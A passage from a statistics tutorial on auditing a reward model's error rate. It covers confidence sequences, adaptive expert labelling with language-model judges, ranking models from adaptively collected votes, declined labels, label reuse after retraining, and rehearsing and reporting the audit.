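$$\text{ordinary: } P(p \in C_n) \ge 0.95 \text{ for every } n, \qquad \text{sequence: } P(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95$$

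The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). A modern way to build one is to bet against each possible error rate $m$. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar, chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing label $i$, and multiplies the money by a factor that depends on the label:

$$\text{money after } n \text{ labels} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(e_i - m)\right]$$

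To test whether the error rate is 30%, an auditor who starts with 1 dollar might set the stake at −1. Each sound pick then multiplies the money by 1.3, and each error multiplies it by 0.3. If the rate really is 30%, the average factor is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, so the game is fair. Because the money also never goes below zero, the chance of ever holding 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40 (Ville's inequality). After 60 labels with 8 errors, the auditor would hold 55 dollars, enough to rule out 30% permanently. A second bet tests whether the true rate is higher than the rate being tested. Together, the two bets have at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate, and the interval consists of the rates not yet ruled out.

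The interval is wider because the guarantee covers every stopping point, including those the auditor would never use. The table shows the margins in the example for a true rate of 14%.

| Labels so far | One planned look | Ten looks, Pocock | Ten looks, O'Brien–Fleming | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±10.8 | ±14.0 | ±25.6 | ±18.4 |
| 100 | ±6.8 | ±8.9 | ±10.2 | ±10.7 |
| 200 | ±4.8 | ±6.3 | ±5.1 | ±7.4 |

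The last column uses a bell-curve boundary tuned to be narrowest at 200 labels. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) shows that such boundaries are valid for large samples under assumptions only slightly stronger than those behind the ordinary interval. All the table's figures for 40 labels are rough. A confidence sequence would need about 480 labels to match the ±4.8 that a single look gives with 200, or 2.4 times as many.

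With a fixed budget of 200 labels, the company should analyze the results once, after all the labels are in, or use the O'Brien–Fleming rule if it wants the option of stopping early after a very bad start. The O'Brien–Fleming rule adds 0.3 points to the final margin of error. A confidence sequence is worth its wider interval when nobody knows in advance how many labels the audit will get.

### Adding cheap labels and selective audits

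Two studies from 2026 combine confidence sequences with the methods from the last three sections. Both use the weighted correction from active selection, instead of the raw label, for their bets. On average, this correction equals the true rate however bad the predictions are, so the bets remain fair.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applied this to wildlife records from Kenya, where companies pay landowners for biodiversity and the payments can depend on species labels that are often wrong. Its method, ATLAS, groups 33,403 records by submitted label and camera station, and sends experts more records from large, uncertain groups. The table gives the median number of expert checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence, on those records and on three public datasets.

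| Dataset | ATLAS, guided selection | ATLAS, random selection | Older confidence sequence | Ordinary interval, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

On the first two datasets, ATLAS needed fewer labels than the ordinary interval even with random selection, because the group predictions removed more variance than the free stopping added. On the other two, ATLAS needed about twice as many labels as the ordinary interval. The ordinary interval had an unfair advantage, since Lin and colleagues gave it the true variance.

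The same team tried a Bayesian model that gives up the guarantee in exchange for fewer checks. With guided selection, it estimated an index of species diversity after a median of 250 checks. The interval at the end of the audit contained the true value in 96 of 100 runs, but every interval along the way contained it in only 71 of the 100 runs. With random selection, that figure was 53. An auditor who follows the tested stopping rule would probably get an interval that contains the true value, but one who stops when the estimate looks favourable could easily choose an interval that misses it.

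In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), several cheap language-model judges score each item as it arrives, and the method uses past human labels to estimate how unpredictable the item's human label is. It then sends the item to a person with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, but never below a set minimum. In simulations with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the method's confidence sequence ended at 47.2% to 52.6%, a width of 5.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the interval from its fixed-size version.

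Their test on 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes is close to a reward-model audit, because it measures how often an automatic judge agrees with people. The agreement rate was about 62%. They needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide (±5), compared with about 1,100 for the robust sampling method of Li, Zrnic and Candès, which they had adapted for repeated looks. But by the formula for a simple random sample, about 360 labels would give that width with one planned look and no judge. On this dataset, being free to stop at any time added many more labels than the judges saved.

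In the simulations, having people label the items on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse than choosing items at random. Choosing items by the judges' own uncertainty worked about as well as random choice, and the learned rule saved about 10% of the labels. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that uniform sampling can be competitive.

### Ranking models while the results steer the comparisons

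The auditor can also use the results so far to choose which models to compare next. Chatbot Arena does this by collecting more votes on new models and on closely ranked ones. Votes are still scarce, and on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's confidence set ran from rank 1 to rank 29.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for ranking models when a site adaptively chooses which pairs to show voters. The site records the probability with which it chose each pair and weights each vote by the inverse of that probability. Without the weights, the ranking can depend on which pairs the site chose, however many votes it collects. For example, if model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of scores fits all three results, and an unweighted Bradley-Terry model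 will best fit the pair the site showed most often.

The method also uses a language-model judge's verdicts on unrated prompts. Each pair of models has its own weight λ on these verdicts, so they can be ignored for pairs where they predict people's votes badly. In synthetic experiments, this let the site make fewer of its costly comparisons and cut the cost by up to 53% at the same precision. The site still has to keep sampling every pair, because Sargent and colleagues prove that, as long as people's votes are noisy, letting a pair's chance of selection shrink to zero removes the usual gain in precision from more data.

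Their guarantee holds only at one evaluation time fixed in advance, so it lets auditors choose comparisons as they go but not stop whenever they like. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, allow both when the goal is only to find the best of several systems. They build a confidence sequence for each system from judge scores and weighted human corrections, and stop when one system's lower limit is above every other system's upper limit. They have so far tested the method only on synthetic data, where coverage was above 98%.

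### Labels that never arrive

Experts sometimes decline to judge a pair because it is outside their speciality, too long or too close to call. If they decline at random, the auditor only loses precision. But the pairs that experts find hardest may also be the ones the reward model gets wrong.

In the example, the auditor sends 160 pairs from group A and 40 from group B. Suppose experts decline 12 of the 40, and the reward model is wrong on all 12. The remaining 28 pairs contain 8 errors, so the error rate in group B appears to be 28.6% instead of 50%. The estimated error rate for the pool falls to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 28.6% = 9.7%, and the 95% interval would contain the true rate of 14% only about half the time. Drawing 12 replacement pairs wouldn't help, since experts would decline the same kind of pair again.

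Weighting by inclusion probability doesn't fix this either. Ao and colleagues assume that the decision to get a human label is independent of what the human would have said, given everything recorded beforehand. They call this assumption mild because the auditor controls the selection, but it is much stronger when the expert can refuse to give a label.

Three quantities determine how bad the damage can be. The answered pairs account for 8 points of error, the declined pairs represent 6% of the pool (30% of group B), and an unknown share $r$ of the declined pairs are errors:

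$$\text{error rate} = 8\% + 6\% \times r$$

The error rate is therefore between 8% and 14%, before sampling error. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens this to about 4% to 18%. This range requires no assumptions about the declined pairs, and the auditor should report it whenever declines are common. The auditor can also use the formula to find how many of the declined pairs would have to be errors to change a conclusion. If the company's limit is 12%, the reward model passes unless more than two-thirds of them are errors.

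To narrow the range, the auditor can draw 6 of the 12 declined pairs at random and pay a senior panel to settle them. If all six are errors, the best estimate of $r$ is 100% and the pool's estimate returns to 14%. Six labels are too few to rule out an $r$ as low as 61%, but the error rate would then be 11.6%, still well above the 9.7% estimated by ignoring the declines. It also helps to ask experts for a best guess and a reason when they want to decline, and to count the declines separately in each group.

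### Reusing the labels after a repair

After the audit, the company will probably want to train the reward model on the errors the audit found. It can't then use the same labels to measure the retrained model's error rate, just as it can't use them to correct a judge that trained on them. A model that had memorised all 200 verdicts would appear to have an error rate below 1.8%, whatever its rate on the rest of the pool.

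Reusing audit labels can give misleading results even when no model is trained on them. If the company tries ten repairs that all leave the true error rate at 14% and keeps the one that does best on the same 200 labels, that repair's measured error rate will average about 10%, assuming the versions' errors are independent. *Data Gluttony* (2025) simulated testing the same patients for a difference in survival after one year and after five, when there was no real difference. When the first test gave a false positive, the second did too 84.8% of the time. One design in that paper avoids the problem by splitting the patients randomly into halves and running each test on a different half.

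The company can do the same by setting aside half the labels, at random within each group, before anyone uses them. The experts judged the two responses, not the reward model, so the company can use the 100 held-back verdicts to test any later version. The groups and their weights also stay the same, even though they came from disagreements with the old model. But 100 labels give a margin of error of about ±6 points, too wide to confirm most repairs.

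A better plan is to collect a few new labels on pairs where the repair changed the model's pick. Suppose the pick changed on 1,000 pairs, 10% of the total, and experts label 50 of these at random, leaving out any that the company used for training. If the new pick is right on 40 of the 50, the error rate has fallen by 10% × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The old labels still measure the old model correctly because they had not yet been used for training, so the company can subtract 6 points from the old estimate of 14% and report an error rate of about 8%.

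### Rehearsing the audit

An auditor can test the whole procedure before buying any labels, on a public dataset where every pair already has one. MultiPref, which has expert verdicts on every pair, would do for a first attempt. The rehearsal has five steps:

1. Choose one expert's verdict per pair as the truth, drop the ties, and run the reward model and the judge on every pair. The true error rate is now known.
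2. Hide the verdicts and carry out the planned audit, with the same groups, number of labels, estimator and stopping rule.
3. Record the estimate, the interval and whether the interval contains the true rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times with new random draws.
5. Compare the average estimate with the truth, and the share of intervals that contain the truth with 95%.

The share from step 5 has a standard error, which follows the same formula as for an error rate. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for 100 runs and 1.0 for 500. Gao, Hu and colleagues used 500 runs in their simulations, which is enough to tell 90% coverage from 95%, but not 94% from 95%. In the example, the ordinary interval from 200 random labels covers the truth about 94% of the time rather than 95%, because the bell curve fits a count of errors only approximately.

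A rehearsal would expose the overconfident selection plan from the previous section and the overly narrow PPI intervals that come from choosing λ with 20 labels. The auditor can also simulate checking the results after every batch, or delete 30% of the labels in group B, removing only labels that record errors, and measure how far the coverage falls.

The rehearsal can't show that the judge will behave the same way on the company's own pool. Errors might be much rarer there, and most intervals are unreliable when errors are rare. An auditor should therefore choose a public set with a similar error rate, or rehearse on several, and settle on a design before seeing any real verdicts.

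### What the report must state

A reader can't interpret an error rate without knowing how the auditor got it. The table lists what the report should contain, using the company's audit with the Neyman split as the example.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of pairs on which the reward model's pick contradicts one expert's verdict, with every pair counting the same |
| Pool | 10,000 pairs, with the prompts' source and the version of the policy that wrote the responses |
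| Inclusion probabilities | 1 in 63 in group A, 1 in 27 in group B |
| Weights | 0.8 for group A's rate, 0.2 for group B's |
| Exclusions | Ties, declined pairs and discarded labels, counted by group (none here) |
| Estimator | Weighted average of the two groups' error rates; the judge's labels used only for grouping |
| Interval | 13.9%, with a 95% interval of 10.2% to 17.7% from the normal formula |
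| Looks taken | One, at 200 labels, a number fixed in advance |

The inclusion probabilities and weights are the easiest entries to leave out. Without them, a reader who recounts the labels will get 21.5% instead of 13.9%.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses language-model judges to produce three kinds of score. Five domain experts checked 135 items for each kind, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels so that rare verdicts got as much attention as common ones. The judges matched the experts' consensus on 89% of verdicts about memorised formulas, 92% of checks on scientific validity and 67% of five-level ratings of structure. The paper states that these statistics describe the judges' reliability on the validation sample, not their average agreement over the raw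 benchmark output.
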